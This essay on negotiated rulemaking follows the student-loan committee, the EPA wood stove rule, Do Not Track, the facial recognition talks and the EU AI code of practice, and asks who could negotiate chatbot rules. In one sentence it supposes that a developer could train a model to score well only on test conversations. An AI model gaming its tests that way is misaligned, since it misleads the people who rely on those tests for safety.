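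The new text was a small concession, as the department's figures in *Reimagining and Improving Student Education (RISE) Session 2, Day 4, Morning* (Department of Education, 2025) show. The eligible subject codes now covered 440,000 students instead of 399,000. But the definition generally required a program that led to a license, and the department could identify only about 13,000 of the additional 41,000 students as being in one. Most of these students were in clinical psychology.

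Kent told the committee that almost every program had asked for the higher limits, and he mentioned several groups, including teachers, pilots and nurse practitioners, so the department knew who was missing. The argument over the definition began in the first session, and the department could have added a seat in the month before the second session.

Colvin also asked Kent to explain publicly how the department had considered workforce needs, because she could no longer remember which conversations had been private. Kent replied that precedent was one of the main considerations. Livestream viewers would have heard that answer but not the caucus discussions behind it.

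### Why the members agreed

Before a trial vote on the definition, Kent warned that if the committee failed to reach consensus, the department could withdraw every concession it had made, including lower payments for some married borrowers, and return to the ten original fields. Kent added that this was "not to bully you into voting". The Department of Education's *Reimagining and Improving Student Education (RISE) Session 2, Day 4, Afternoon* (2025) records four thumbs up and five sideways, including those of Lilly, Colvin and the public colleges' representative.

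The final vote, later that afternoon, covered all 17 provisions at once, and members could no longer hold their thumbs sideways. Bob Carey, who represented military borrowers, abstained, and everyone else voted yes. The committee's protocols did not count an abstention as dissent, so the department had consensus about a day after it first showed members the new definition.

Nobody gave a reason during the final vote. Holt had said the day before that taxpayers' biggest concern was durability, and that the department's legal justifications made this "a very durable rule". Carey had complained that afternoon about not seeing the text the department had promised on protections for other loan programs, which may explain the abstention. *Consensus Reached on Reforms to Federal Student Aid*, from NAICU, an association of private colleges, gives the clearest explanation for the remaining votes,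 reporting that negotiators accepted the narrow definition to keep the department from taking back its other concessions.

A nurses' representative would have had less reason to accept. The department threatened to return from eleven fields to ten, and neither list included nursing. Unless nurses cared a lot about the repayment concessions, they would have lost little by voting no, and one no vote would have prevented consensus. The absence of the excluded professions therefore probably made the agreement possible.

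But a veto would not have won nurses the higher limits. The department could have written its own definition, perhaps an even narrower one, and the nurses would still have had to go to court. A veto would mainly have stopped the department from claiming that everyone had agreed. It would also have left more critics free to speak, since Kent said the consensus meant that negotiators and their employers would not comment negatively on the proposed rule.

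### What the lawsuits were about

The department published its proposal in January 2026 and received more than 80,000 comments. About 97% objected, according to the unions' complaint. The final rule came out on May 1 with the definition unchanged.

Twenty-five states and the District of Columbia sued on May 19, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn's *Twenty-Five States Plus D.C. ‘RISE’ Up in Lawsuit* (2026). Six professional associations sued two days later and asked for an emergency order, according to the firm's *Nurse Associations and Others Also RISE Up in Second Lawsuit* (2026). They represented nurse practitioners, nursing colleges, public-health schools, teachers and family therapists, among others. The court combined their case with one from physician assistants' groups.

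On June 24 Judge Beryl Howell paused the main parts of the definition. She objected to the department's "more stringent requirements", which Congress had not authorized it to add, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Judge blocks Trump plan that would limit graduate student loans in nursing* (2026). According to the Advanced Professional Workforce Alliance's *Coalition Update* (2026), the order suspended the conditions that a degree be at doctoral level, take six years, belong to certain subject codes and lead to unsupervised practice. It left the loan caps in place.

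The department answered with a temporary list of 29 professional degrees, including several in nursing. It also removed about 25 programs, among them theology studies and applied psychology (ABC News, *Nursing gains 'professional' label for student loans after judge's ruling*, 2026). Courts can correct one exclusion without hearing from everyone affected. Here, a lawsuit by nurses and others led to lower loan limits for some theology students, who had been no better represented on the committee than the nurses.

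Howell's preliminary order found that the challengers were likely to win but did not decide the case. The pause lasts until the court orders otherwise, according to AAPA's *Block on ED’s Definition of “Professional Degree” Is the First, Not Final* (2026). It is probably still in force, since there appear to be no public reports of a final ruling or a successful appeal as of early December 2026. The American Nurses Association and others have a separate suit, according to Fennemore's *A Tale of Two More Matters* (2026), and the AFL-CIO, two other unions and National Nurses United filed theirs on August 11.

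The department left the nurses out and ended up in court, but Howell objected that the definition departed from the statute, and a nurse's agreement would not have changed that. The states sued too, even though state officials had a seat and their representative, Scott Kemp, voted yes. Kemp was a student-loan advocate at Virginia's higher-education council and had no power to commit 25 attorneys general.

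Two other complaints had little to do with membership. The condition about unsupervised practice is not in the text the committee approved, so the department added it later. The associations also argued that the department had to publish the final rule by November 1, 2025, for it to take effect the following July; the committee did not vote until November 6.

Exclusion therefore explains the consensus better than it explains the lawsuits. If an excluded profession had taken part, the department would probably have had an open disagreement in November instead of a unanimous text that a judge blocked in June. That disagreement would have been useful information, but the department had already heard the same objection from Lilly and kept its list closed.

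### Who would represent the people affected by a chatbot?

The nurses at least had associations that had their own lawyers, and a statute to sue under. Most people affected by a chatbot's rules have neither, and a company that convened its own talks would have even more freedom than the department did.

The users of a general-purpose chatbot may live in a hundred countries and have little in common except the product. They will disagree, within countries as well as between them, about whether it should discuss contraception with a fifteen-year-old. "Users" can't be a single interest on that question, just as "borrowers" wasn't one when the committee had to say who counted as a professional. Splitting users by country wouldn't be enough, because a religious parent in Texas may agree with one in Jakarta and disagree with the neighbors.

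A convener who starts from the company's list of accounts will also miss people who never use the chatbot. A man might ask it to work out where his former wife now lives, or a pupil might ask for a humiliating story about a teacher. The former wife and the teacher need the chatbot to refuse what the user wants. The convener could find such people by going through common kinds of requests and asking whom the answer could hurt besides the user. Domestic-violence shelters could speak for some of them. Others, such as people whom a chatbot has described falsely to a stranger, may not know they have anything to complain about.

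Children usually depend on adult organizations to speak for them. A committee could include teenagers, but federal negotiated rules up to 1996 took a median of 651 days, long enough for a sixteen-year-old member to be almost eighteen by the end. Younger children would need an advocate whose only duty is to them, perhaps like the ones courts appoint in custody disputes. The company should not choose or pay that advocate directly, because it would then be selecting someone it has to negotiate with.

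Even well-organized groups disagree internally. The AFL-CIO is a federation of 65 unions whose members include nurses, teachers, journalists and musicians. A musician may want a model to refuse to write songs in a living artist's style, while a teacher may want one for a lesson. If one delegate speaks for both, the federation settles the disagreement internally, where the other negotiators can't see it. The delegate could instead report the split and let each side send someone to negotiate that question. This would be more honest, but it would add people and vetoes to the negotiation.

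### Lotteries, elections and national talks

Drawing members by lot makes it harder for a company to pick its own critics, if someone independent runs the draw. But it often leaves small minorities without a seat. If a company filled 25 seats by choosing users at random, a group with 4% of users would get one seat on average, but it would get none about 36% of the time (0.96²⁵ ≈ 0.36). A group with 1% would get none about 78% of the time. With 100 seats, these figures fall to about 2% and 37%, but getting a hundred people to all agree on a text would be very hard.

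The organizer could reserve seats for small groups, but would then have to decide which groups matter, which is the same problem the convener faced. A lottery among users also excludes non-users. Members chosen by lottery have no constituents to commit to an agreement, so the other side gets less in return for a concession. They would also need pay and training. A more modest use would be to add two or three randomly chosen people to a committee of organizations. They would be too few to represent users statistically, but they could ask about people nobody had mentioned.

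Elections give people a representative they can remove. But the only obvious voter roll is the company's list of accounts, which leaves out non-users and may count some people more than once. Few users would recognize the candidates, so the groups best at mobilizing supporters would probably win. Proportional voting could stop one large bloc from taking every seat, but it would not raise turnout.

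A cheaper option is to rely on organizations whose members already elect their leaders, such as unions, but this covers only people who have joined. National Nurses United, for instance, represents 225,000 nurses but not students who hope to become nurses. Accountability also takes time. When the department presented its new definition, Colvin asked it to delay the trial vote until the colleges had consulted their constituents, but the department asked for a preliminary show of thumbs anyway. Negotiators who have a day to consider a text can't consult many people. An AI company that wanted accountable representatives would have to leave weeks between the final draft and the vote, and pay for translation if the representatives' members spoke different languages.

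Separate national talks would make the convener's job easier. Each country has its own organizations and courts, and often a legislature that could act if the talks failed, which gives the company a reason to concede something. But at the EPA negotiators' average of 2,224 hours each, talks with a committee of 25 would take about 55,600 hours, and talks in 30 countries would take nearly 1.7 million. Only the company would have to take part in all the talks, but an international charity for children might want to.

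Countries would also have very unequal power. A company might accept strict terms to stay in a large market but withdraw from a small one or ignore its terms. People in countries that held no talks would get the company's default rules, possibly ones that Americans had negotiated for themselves. Rules negotiated in one country could also affect people in another. If one country's negotiators let a chatbot help users track down private individuals, someone there could use it to find a woman who had fled abroad. She would have had no vote in those talks, even if her new country had held its own.

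## How long do negotiated rules last?

A judge paused the 2025 student-loan committee's definition of a professional degree less than eight months after a committee member called it "a very durable rule". A rule can last in the sense that its text stays in force, that the parties keep supporting it, or that it still fits the facts. These don't always happen together. An agency can keep a limit in force long after most products have passed it, and a new administration can repeal a rule that still works.

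The main studies of negotiated rulemaking did not measure how long the rules lasted. Coglianese looked at how long rules took to write and whether people sued, while Kerwin and Langbein asked participants what they thought. In 2000 Freeman and Langbein described most claims in the debate as largely untested. A good study of durability would follow negotiated rules and similar ordinary ones for decades. This section relies instead on two extreme cases, a rule on wood stoves that stood for 27 years and one on career colleges that kept changing with the administration. These cases can suggest why rules last, but they can't show how long a typical negotiated rule lasts.

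### The wood stove agreement

In the mid-1980s Americans were installing between 670,000 and a million new wood stoves a year, and in some places wood smoke was a dominant source of air pollution. In *Negotiated Rulemaking at EPA*, Doniger (1987) explained why the parties agreed to negotiate. He represented the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that had sued and won a deadline for the EPA's wood stove rule. The NRDC wanted a seat in the negotiations because the EPA normally worked out such standards with the industry, out of public view. The stove makers, mostly small companies, faced inconsistent standards in Oregon and Colorado, and other states were threatening to add their own. State officials said they would go along with a good federal standard but would otherwise set their own.

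The committee met six times between March and August 1986, with Harter as convener. For stoves without a catalyst to burn off the smoke, the manufacturers' association first offered a limit of 12.7 grams of smoke an hour. NRDC, the states and a consumer group wanted 7 grams from 1988 and 5 from 1990. They settled on 7.5 grams from 1990. (The two sides averaged emissions differently, so their opening figures are only roughly comparable.)

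The manufacturers worried at least as much about timing. Stoves sell seasonally, so a company could lose most of a year's production if a testing lab ran a few months late. The committee agreed that if the labs fell more than six months behind, the EPA would temporarily certify stoves on the manufacturer's own data. The association made its last offer on the smoke limits only after the parties had largely settled the timing issue.

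The states also got a limit in grams per hour that they could use in their own air-quality plans, and the consumer group got labels and a longer warranty on catalysts. NRDC got stricter limits than the industry wanted and random retests of certified stoves. The talks nearly failed in the fifth session, when the manufacturers hinted they might leave. The EPA replied that if they did, it would write a stricter standard itself, and a representative of state officials reminded the manufacturers that several states had standards ready.

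At the last meeting the members decided to ask the head of the EPA for enough money to carry out the agreement. An EPA official said he had promised his support if they reached consensus. An observer from the president's budget office remarked that the agency might have sent somebody who could guarantee the funds.

The EPA published the rule in February 1988. Nobody challenged it in court, though Funk thought somebody should have. Shapiro (2019) explains in *Law, Expertise and Rulemaking Legitimacy* that Funk argued the Clean Air Act allowed the EPA to regulate people who use stoves, but not to set manufacturing requirements and ban the sale of stoves that failed them. Yet the agency could enforce the final rule only against manufacturers, not owners. The groups best placed to make Funk's argument in court had promised not to sue.

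The rule's survival therefore isn't evidence that it was lawful. But the negotiation probably wasn't the only reason the EPA read the statute as it did, because the agency regulated the manufacture of new heaters again in 2015 through ordinary rulemaking.

### Success or neglect?

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review such standards at least every eight years, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *EPA's Wood Stove / Wood Heater Regulations*. The first review was due in 1996. The EPA lists some amendments in 1998, but it did not revise the limits until March 2015. The Congressional Research Service (2014) had described the review as 18 years overdue. The environmental law group Earthjustice had gone to court over the delay, according to its *Statement on Updated EPA Standards for Wood Heating Equipment*.

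The wood stove industry seems to have remained content with the negotiated rule. Most people in the industry acknowledge that the 1988 rule saved them from a patchwork of state laws, according to *Wood Stoves and Washington Lobbyists*, a Biodiesel Magazine column from the Alliance for Green Heat, which promotes cleaner wood heating. But the Alliance also reports that hundreds of stove makers closed in the late 1980s because they couldn't afford the cleaner technology. Many small makers had never belonged to the association that negotiated for the industry. Support for the rule may therefore partly reflect survivorship bias, since the companies with the most reason to complain were gone.

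The limits themselves became outdated. The first step of the 2015 rule only matched a standard that Washington State had set in 1995, and 130 of the 145 stove models on the market already met it, so delaying that step probably did little harm. The delay mattered more for the second step, which cut the limit for stoves by another 56% starting in 2020, and for furnaces and boilers. The EPA did not include furnaces and boilers until 2015, although the 1986 committee, which had exempted them, left the agency free to add them if new data justified it.

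Such delays have long effects because people keep stoves for decades, and a stove made under a weak limit can give off extra smoke for thirty years. The Congressional Research Service reports that 11.5 million homes heated with wood, while manufacturers sold about 270,000 new heaters a year.

On this evidence, the first eight years look like a success and the next 19 mostly like neglect. The agreement helps explain both. Manufacturers had one national standard and no reason to ask for a stricter one. The EPA had issued the rule that NRDC's lawsuit pushed it to write, and it had other rules to work on. People who breathed the smoke had a reason to reopen the deal, but the committee that might have heard from them no longer existed.

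The 2015 rule met more opposition early on. Fifty-nine days after publication, the heater company Tulikivi U.S. (2015) asked a court to review it. In 2018 the House of Representatives passed a bill to delay the second step by three years, and the EPA itself proposed giving retailers longer to sell older furnaces and boilers. The new rule would probably have met more resistance than the earlier one even if the makers of furnaces and boilers had helped write it, because they bore 88% of its cost and had never faced federal limits before. Negotiation may therefore not be the reason the earlier rule met little opposition for two decades.

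### The tests outlived the limits

A limit of 7.5 grams works only if the test behind it is reliable. In 2021 a group of air agencies from eight states called the EPA's stove certification a "systemic failure", according to Energy News Network's *Report finds systemic failure in EPA wood stove tests* (2021). Floodlight's *Natural but deadly* reports that Alaskan officials looked for certification reports that met all the rules and couldn't find one. One newer stove polluted so much that it would have failed even the 1988 standard.

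The EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, also found the program ineffective in *The EPA's Residential Wood Heater Program Does Not Provide Reasonable Assurance* (2023), and it criticized the agency's oversight again in its *Management Implication Report* (2024). In one case, a lab had acted as its own independent certifier, according to E&E News' *EPA watchdog assails wood stove reg oversight*.

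These failures came decades after the negotiation and under a different rule, so blaming the 1986 committee for them would be unfair. But the EPA still relied on outside labs, as it had since 1988, and the labs still burned neat stacks of lumber. When the agency proposed using split logs, which people actually burn, manufacturers objected that they would have to recertify stoves that had already passed, and that some might fail. The EPA acknowledges that the 2015 rule kept lumber as the test fuel. Companies had built their products around the old test, so they had a reason to defend it whether or not it was still good.

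The negotiators were right to worry about money for enforcement, but one agency head's promise of support doesn't bind the next, let alone the one in office thirty years later.

### Five rounds on gainful employment

The Department of Education has to negotiate its student-aid rules, and it has repeatedly negotiated the definition of "gainful employment". Career programs, including most programs at for-profit colleges, can receive federal student aid only if they prepare students for such employment. Since 2009 the department has tried to define the term by comparing graduates' debts with their earnings, so that programs with poor results would lose their aid.

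| Negotiations | Consensus on gainful employment? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2009 to January 2010 | No | The Obama administration issued its main rule in June 2011, and a judge struck down most of it a year later |
| September to December 2013 | No | The Obama administration issued a new rule in October 2014 |
| December 2017 to March 2018 | No | The Trump administration repealed the rule in July 2019 |
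| January to March 2022 | No | The Biden administration issued another rule in October 2023 |

A fifth committee did reach consensus in January 2026. By then Congress had passed its own earnings test for college programs, which settled much of what the earlier committees had fought over.

The first four rounds ended without agreement, so they aren't evidence that agreements collapse when the government changes. They do show that a legal duty to negotiate doesn't give anyone a reason to agree. When talks failed, the department could write the rule it wanted, so negotiators who had its support had little need to compromise. The others could hope for a better result after the next election.

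### Who would gain by reopening the rule?

People leave a rule alone when reopening it looks like a bad bet. Suppose a college association would gain 10 points if a new rule went its way and lose 10 if it went the other way, and that the fight would cost it 2. If its chance of winning is *p*, it can expect

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) − 2 = 20*p* − 12

points from reopening the rule. That is positive only if *p* is above 60%. Under a hostile administration, with a 20% chance, the association expects to lose 8 points and keeps quiet. Under a friendly one, with an 80% chance, it expects to gain 4 and asks for new talks. Nothing in the rule itself has changed.

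The stove makers had less to gain from a weaker federal limit because the states might have responded with their own limits. An agreement is therefore safer if each party would lose something it values if the whole text were renegotiated, even after an election. A chatbot developer that had built its products and tests around a negotiated rule might be in this position. But it could change its mind within a month if the rule forbade a profitable new feature.

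The convening authority also has to stay committed. The EPA kept the stove rule in force but didn't update it, while the Department of Education changed its aims with each administration. A company could change its aims faster than either agency, after a change of chief executive or a bad quarter. A contract that let the other parties enforce the agreement would help more than a statement of good intentions.

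The third condition is a scheduled review. The stove rule always required one, but review dates were still missed. Environmentalists could at least sue when that happened. Critics of a chatbot company would need a similar right, or the company could skip any review it found inconvenient.

### How could an agreed AI rule be revised?

The EPA's eight-year cycle is twice as long as ChatGPT has existed. An AI rule can become outdated within months, so before signing one, the parties should agree on how they will change it.

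Negotiators could make the agreed text permanent. Parents would then know what they had been promised, and outside testers could compare one model with the next. A flat ban on encouraging children to keep secrets might hold up well, but a limit on how long a chatbot may remember a conversation might not. If a developer began training its models on teenagers' conversations, the models could retain traces of them even after the developer deleted every transcript. The developer could claim to have kept the rule, though parents would have lost most of what they bargained for. A legislature can replace an outdated text, as Colorado did with its 2024 AI law, but doing so reopens every settled compromise.

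Review dates avoid this if the parties also decide what happens when a review fails. If the old rule stays in force, whoever likes it can block any change. If the rule expires, a developer that prefers no rule only has to wait. It might be better to keep the old rule and bar the developer from offering the disputed new feature to minors until the parties agree. That would give the developer a reason to attend, although a child-safety group could then hold up a useful feature for months. The parties might need an arbitrator to break such deadlocks. They could also let any member call an early review when a new feature appears.

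A standing committee could respond faster. Federal negotiating committees normally end once the final rule is out, but Schuck and Kochevar suggest that negotiated rulemaking might benefit from several rounds, as in talks between unions and employers. Members who expect to meet again can give way now in return for something later, and they remember what they meant by an ambiguous phrase. But if a committee of 25 met for two eight-hour days each quarter, its members would spend a combined 1,600 hours a year in meetings alone. Small groups struggled to afford a single EPA negotiation, so a small charity might drop out after a year or two and leave the company's staff as the only people who knew the history of the rules. Those who stayed might also become reluctant to embarrass people they saw every few months. Paying the charities from an independent fund and rotating some seats would reduce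 both risks.

Delegated updating takes less of everyone's time. The committee agrees on the aim and lets somebody else adjust the details. Doniger describes a negotiation over penalties for truck engines that failed emission standards, in which the parties first settled the form of a formula and later argued over its numbers. On the last day, a budget official tried different values on a portable computer until everyone accepted the results. A chatbot committee could likewise agree that memories about a child's health must expire, and let a technical panel test for both manipulation and missed signs of crisis before choosing a limit between, say, six and 72 hours.

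Letting a panel change the details is risky because the details may be most of the rule. A teenager who is in trouble on Monday and comes back on Wednesday would be treated differently under a 72-hour rule than under a six-hour one. New York's attorney general, who has a similar power over the state's chatbot rules, answers to voters, whereas a panel that the developer appointed would answer to the developer. Narrow limits on what the panel may change would reduce this risk but would send more questions back to the committee.

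The parties could also use a formula to update the rule. At the fourth wood-stove session, the budget office's observer proposed basing the next limit on the average emissions of the stoves people bought. If half the stoves sold were 50% cleaner than the limit and the rest just met it, the next limit would fall by 25%. The observer later said that both NRDC and the manufacturers had been afraid of the uncertainty. The committee didn't adopt the formula, though it might have prevented the 19 years of neglect.

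A similar formula could tighten the permitted rate of harmful replies to teenagers as chatbots improved. But a developer might hold back improvements if it expected them to lead to a stricter limit, and its engineers could train a model to do well only on the test conversations. The formula would then keep lowering the limit without making real conversations safer, much as the EPA lowered its limits for stoves while labs kept testing them with lumber.

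## What happened when rules for digital technology were negotiated?

The wood stove and student-loan committees worked for agencies that could write the rule themselves if the talks failed. Negotiations over digital technology have often taken place without such an agency. Three of them are especially close to the problem of writing rules for AI. One dealt with a browser signal for refusing online tracking, another with commercial facial recognition, and the third with the general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

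| | Do Not Track, 2011–2019 | Facial recognition, 2014–2016 | EU code for general-purpose AI, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | World Wide Web Consortium | US Commerce Department | EU AI Office |
| Members | Browser makers, advertisers, privacy groups, researchers | Trade associations, privacy and consumer groups | About 1,000 participants from industry, civil society and academia |
| Who settled the text | The chairs, if the group could not reach consensus | Whoever was still taking part | Independent chairs |
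| If the talks failed | Tracking continued | Companies carried on as before, except where state law stopped them | The AI Act still applied, and the Commission could write the rules |
| Main dispute | What counts as tracking | Consent to being identified | Which risks to assess, and copyright |
| Result | A specification that few websites honored | Voluntary guidelines | A code that most large Western developers signed |

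### Do Not Track

Advertising companies record which websites people visit and use this to choose which ads to show them. In 2011, several browsers began to let users send a signal, called Do Not Track, with every request for a web page. Microsoft added it to Internet Explorer in March and Apple added it to Safari in April, according to the technology news site LWN. But websites could ignore the signal, because nobody had settled what it required them to do.

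The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes technical standards for the web, formed a working group that September to settle it. W3C groups try to reach consensus, but their chairs can decide over objections if they have to. Websites and advertisers are free to ignore the resulting standard.

The members disagreed about what users were refusing. Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting people's browsing histories across different websites. The Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of advertising trade groups, proposed a much narrower rule. According to the law firm Perkins Coie (2013), companies would have had to limit how long they kept the addresses of the pages a person visited, but could have gone on collecting and using general information about the person's presumed interests. If someone read twelve pages about flights to Lisbon, an advertiser might have had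 to delete the twelve addresses but could have kept the label "interested in travel". That label gives an advertiser most of what it needs, but a privacy advocate would see it as a product of the tracking the user had refused.

Default settings made the dispute worse. In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal unless the user turned it off. Advertisers objected that a default doesn't show what a user wants. That is true, but the same objection applies to the older default, under which companies treated a user's silence as permission to track.

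A lot of money depended on the answer. Suppose one user in ten turns the signal on, and a browser with 40% of the market then turns it on for all its users. The share of people sending the signal rises from 10% to 46%, so advertisers who honor it lose more than four times as many users. Perkins Coie reports that the alliance made its proposal in response to rising use of the signal. Advertisers might have tolerated a stricter rule if fewer people had invoked it.

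The working group's specification eventually required the signal to reflect a deliberate choice by the user, as the advertisers wanted. But websites couldn't tell whether a signal came from the user's choice or Microsoft's, which gave companies an excuse to ignore it. People negotiating rules for chatbots could face the same problem with default settings, since a rule that lets teenagers control a chatbot's memory would have a much larger effect if memory started switched off.

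In July 2013, after thousands of emails and eight face-to-face meetings, the group rejected the alliance's proposal. The alliance withdrew in September. Its managing director, Mastria (2013), wrote to W3C that the alliance no longer believed the group could produce a "workable" solution and would convene its own forum. Mastria also accused Peter Swire, until recently the group's co-chair, of abandoning W3C's usual procedure. Swire (2013) replied that the alliance had picked his actions as its most convenient excuse for leaving.

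Before the alliance left, Swire, an experienced negotiator whom W3C had brought in to find a deal, had resigned to join a task force on surveillance, and the privacy advocate Jonathan Mayer had left that summer, according to MediaPost's *Digital Ad Alliance No Longer Aligned, Pulls Out Of Web Privacy Initiative* (2013). Next TV's *DAA Exits W3C Do Not Track Working Group* reported that some associations on the alliance's board stayed in the group. But the alliance's departure made advertisers much less likely to follow any text the group produced, and in 2014 the alliance asked W3C to drop the effort, according to Associations Now (2014).

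The group carried on for more than four years. Under its last charter, W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group Charter* (2016), one staff member spent a tenth of his working time supporting it. The group finished a technical specification and published a document on what complying with the signal would involve. W3C closed the group in January 2019 because, according to its *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, too few companies had deployed the system and there was no sign that others planned to.

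The Center for Digital Democracy's *Digital Ad Lobby withdraws from Do-Not Track at WC3* blamed the alliance for opposing a system that would have put consumers in control. That may be right about the alliance's motives, but Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who took part in the talks, better explained why the alliance was free to oppose the system. The compliance company Secure Privacy quotes his view that the talks could have succeeded only if failing to agree had been worse for the industry than agreeing. The Federal Trade Commission endorsed Do Not Track, but Congress never gave the agency the power to make anyone comply.

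### Facial recognition

In 2012 the Obama administration proposed a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights. It also directed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, to oversee codes of conduct on how those rights would apply to particular businesses, as Hunton's *NTIA Releases Facial Recognition Technology Best Practices* (2016) explains. Congress never passed the bill, so when NTIA's talks on facial recognition began in February 2014, companies and advocates were negotiating how to apply rights that were not law.

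Trade associations for advertisers, software companies and makers of biometric equipment took part, along with privacy and consumer groups. NTIA convened the meetings but left the participants to write the text. It had no rule of its own to impose if they failed.

In June 2015, after 16 months, nine groups left the talks, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Common Sense Media, which later helped develop New York's chatbot law. Their joint statement, published by EFF (2015), stressed that people can't change their faces the way they can change a password or credit card number. The groups had asked for what they considered the bare minimum, that people be able to walk down a public street without companies they had never heard of identifying them by name. They said they were "unable to obtain agreement even with that basic, specific premise"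 (quoted in Common Dreams, 2015).

The trade group NetChoice answered that everyone wanted the same outcome. According to AFP's *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition tech* (2015), NetChoice thought consensus was possible on transparency, notice, data security and users' control over sharing their data with outsiders. These are real protections, but they start after a company has scanned someone's face. A shop could photograph a customer, match the photograph to a name and use the result without sharing it. The parties could have agreed on many safeguards and still disagreed about whether the shop should be able to do this at all.

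Some companies held themselves to stricter standards than their associations did. In CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*, Alvaro Bedoya, a Georgetown privacy scholar who took part in the talks, said that most leading companies turned facial recognition on only if customers chose it, because of state laws and "just good business sense". A 2008 Illinois law, for instance, requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face, and lets people sue. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a case under the law.

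An association may refuse to write down what its leading members already do because it also has to keep its least willing members happy, and because even a company that asks for consent today may want the freedom to stop. In *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, Grant (2015) similarly argued on behalf of the Consumer Federation of America that companies had no incentive to accept anything that might limit their current "or future business practices".

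The remaining participants finished in June 2016. NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process* states carefully that "a group of stakeholders came to consensus". Only those who had stayed needed to agree, which was easier once the main opponents had left. The nurses' absence probably made agreement easier for the student-loan committee too, although the nurses had never had a seat on it.

NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use* let each company decide how to follow the guidelines. It called detailed practices "not feasible or practical" because companies use the technology for such different purposes, from unlocking accounts to guarding buildings. That is a reasonable objection to a single detailed rule, but the participants could have written separate rules for a few common uses. Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice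 Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) said the guidelines offered "no real protection for individuals" and confirmed that leaving the negotiations had been right.

By leaving, the advocates lost their chance to improve the guidelines, which might have been somewhat better if they had stayed. But staying would have let the trade associations present the result as an agreement with the country's main privacy groups. Because no law backed the talks, the advocates could withhold little besides their signature.

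### The EU code for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as a model helping someone carry out a major cyberattack. The Act states these duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice explains how to meet them.

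Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show the European Commission, the EU's executive, that it meets its duties in some other way. The code mostly covers what companies do rather than how their models behave. For example, one commitment concerns who inside a company is responsible for managing risk.

The Commission's AI Office began the drafting in September 2024. It appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, and about 1,000 participants could give them feedback in meetings and workshops (Euronews, 2025). According to the European Commission, participants could comment during the meetings or in writing within two weeks. The chairs published three drafts, collected comments on each, and finished in July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

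This was consultation, because the chairs drafted the text and did not need consensus. Participants never voted, and the chairs sometimes adopted provisions that many participants rejected. No charity or writers' association had the veto that a member of a US negotiating committee normally has.

The developers had no veto over the text either, but they could refuse to sign it, and everyone knew during the drafting that a code none of them signed would be nearly useless. So Google was doing something closer to bargaining, while the charities were only being consulted. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organization LobbyControl, quotes an unnamed civil society representative as saying that the drafters wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign".

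### Privileged access and a weaker text

The AI Office invited model developers to dedicated workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 15 US companies among those invited, nearly half the total. Around 350 other organizations had no access to these workshops, and sources said the AI Office did not circulate the minutes, though it had promised to. At the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted for the ones they wanted the chairs to answer. They couldn't unmute themselves or write in a chat, but they could react with emojis.

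Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, said civil society got one workshop of its own, near the end, where participants heard that only minor changes were still possible. Some organizations had one or two people following the whole process. The secretary general of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants, didn't get one, and wrote down names from the screen to look for allies, whereas negotiators on a committee of 25 know who the other members are.

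Google made the opposite complaint, that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered the developers. They did, among the 1,000 people taking part, but this mattered less than it would have in a vote because the chairs could give any comment as much weight as they liked.

The investigation also claimed that lobbying had weakened the text. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk, and the third draft made this change. It also replaced a requirement for "copyright due diligence" on datasets that developers got from others with only "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Fortune (2025) reported in March that lawmakers who had helped shape the AI Act were also worried that the text was being weakened. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the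 Commission of again giving a few leading US companies privileged access as the drafting ended.

The timing of the changes is consistent with successful lobbying but doesn't prove it. The chairs had a legal reason to move discrimination off the required list, because the Act defines systemic risks as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can discriminate too. The final code names four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Leading members of the European Parliament accepted the result as a compromise that kept the core protections.

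The Commission had not replied to Corporate Europe Observatory when the investigation came out, though it described the drafting in general as inclusive and transparent. The investigators had also asked about conflicts of interest, because consultants who helped the AI Office run the process had business ties to model developers. They complained to the European Ombudswoman about these conflicts in June 2025, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

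A co-chair of the copyright group has since defended the developers' extra access. Under the Act, the AI Office may invite developers to take part in drawing up a code, while other stakeholders may only "support the process". Developers are also the only ones who can sign the code, they know the technology best, and the chairs were free to meet anyone else who asked. These are good reasons to hold technical workshops with developers, but they do less to justify withholding the minutes from everyone else.

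### Who signed, and how the Commission uses the code

In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list.

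Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", ITPro reported. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it has to prove its compliance in another way and may get more questions from the AI Office.

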